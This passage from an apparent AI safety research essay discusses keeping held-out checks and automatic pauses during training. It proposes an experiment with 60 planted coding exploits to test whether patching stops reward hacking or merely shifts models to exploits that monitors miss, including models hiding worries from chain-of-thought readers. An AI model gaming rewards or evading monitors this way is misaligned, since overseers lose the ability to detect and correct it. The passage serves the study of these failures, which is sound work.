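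Developers also have to decide how much training to discard. Continuing from the failed model avoids repeating training, but it keeps whatever the model has learned about evading checks. *Putting up Bumpers* warns that each rewind could throw away a large part of an expensive run. It also makes an exception to rewinding and retraining when a warning sign casts doubt on the checks themselves. For example, a model might misbehave in a staged scenario while the tools that read its internal computations show nothing wrong. Retraining until those tools show nothing wrong would then be pointless.

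Stopping a run is easier to enforce if it doesn't depend on a decision made under pressure. A reserve check could trigger an automatic pause, as OpenAI's new monitors do when staff can't resolve an alert in time. The developer would write down beforehand which result stops the run and who may restart it.

Once a reserve check finds a failure, it is no longer fully held out, because the developer knows that the last method failed and will choose the next one accordingly, even if nobody reads the transcripts. If people do read the transcripts to find the cause, they are using the check to guide patches, and the developer needs a new reserve check. The supply of good checks therefore limits how many serious failures a developer can investigate.

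### An experiment to measure the leak

The value of these remedies depends on how often patches fix a model rather than lead it to another exploit. An experiment could measure this by giving teams the same flawed training environments and varying what they learn from a check.

The organisers would plant 60 exploits in a set of coding environments and divide them at random into two sets of 30, A and B. They would write an exact detector for each exploit, such as a comparison of files before and after, and keep the detectors secret. They would then build two imperfect checks from a language-model monitor, one that reports only exploits from set A and one that reports only those from set B.

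Half the teams would use check A and half would use check B, so each half could see the exploits hidden from the other. If teams with check A ended up with less cheating from set A than teams with check B, the check must have caused the difference, and the size of that difference would measure the leak.

Every team would start from the same checkpoint, in which the model already uses exploits from both sets occasionally, and would patch and retrain over five rounds. The teams would fall into four groups:

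1. Teams with no feedback know only that the environments contain exploits.
2. Teams with one-bit feedback learn after each round whether the check's flag rate fell.
3. Teams with full feedback read every transcript that the check flags.
4. Teams in the penalty group get no feedback, but the organisers subtract the check's verdict from the model's reward.

The tasks must be hard enough that cheating earns more reward than honest work, and each round must include enough training for the model to switch exploits. Any hidden exploit the patches leave open must also keep earning reward, as it would in production. In an earlier experiment, training against easily caught cheating didn't fully prevent cheating that was harder to catch. Clymer (2025) notes in *Does training against misalignment remove it?* that the models still earned reward for the harder-to-catch cheating, so the result reveals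 little about models that gain nothing by cheating. The experiment is closer to the patching loop, where unnoticed exploits still earn reward.

After each round, the organisers would use their exact detectors to measure visible and hidden cheating. They would also run each model in the original environments, where all 60 exploits still work, to distinguish patches that only closed an exploit from patches that changed the model. In these environments, a repaired model would use fewer hidden exploits than the models of teams without feedback, and a rerouted model would use more. The organisers would also test each model on a separate set of ordinary tasks, like the "usefulness distribution" in Clymer's design, to see whether a team had reduced cheating by making the model worse at its work.

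People who fear that patching wears out checks and people who consider it much safer than training on them would predict different results.

| Group | If patching mostly reroutes | If patching mostly repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Visible and hidden cheating fall equally | The same |
| One bit | Visible cheating falls slightly faster than hidden | Both fall slightly faster than without feedback |
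| Full transcripts | Visible cheating nears zero, hidden cheating rises above the no-feedback level | Visible cheating nears zero, hidden cheating falls below the no-feedback level |
| Penalty | Much the same as with full transcripts, and some visible exploits reappear in disguise | Much more hidden and disguised cheating than with full transcripts |

The most important comparison is between hidden cheating in models from teams with full transcripts and in models from teams without feedback. The check's own results can't show which side is right, because both sides expect it to flag almost nothing after several rounds of full feedback. If hidden cheating is about equal in the two groups, the transcripts helped teams close visible exploits without otherwise improving or harming the model, but the check still lost most of its value.

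Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* outlines a smaller version of this test. Researchers would train a model against some examples of reward hacking, then measure how often it cheats in ways the examples didn't cover. Varying the number of examples would show how many are needed for the fix to generalize. The proposal also recommends reading the chain of thought to see whether the model has become less willing to cheat or only more worried about getting caught. The larger experiment could use this measure too, though a model might learn not to write such worries down.

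The computing would be affordable. With eight teams in each group, five rounds and three random seeds per round, the experiment needs 480 training runs. If each run took about three hours on four graphics processors, like those in *Steering RL Training*, they would take 5,760 processor-hours in total. The teams' time would cost more, because several rounds of diagnosis and repair would take much longer than the single working day that Chen and colleagues allowed. AI agents could replace the teams in a first version, with the advantage that they would start with no memory of the checks.

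The results would apply most directly to small models and planted exploits. A larger model might find exploits that the organisers hadn't planted and their detectors would miss. It might also recognise the original environments as a test. A developer could reduce the first problem by using exploits from its own past training runs, as Anthropic did with its 80 hackable environments, and hiding half of those exploits from the people who write the patches.
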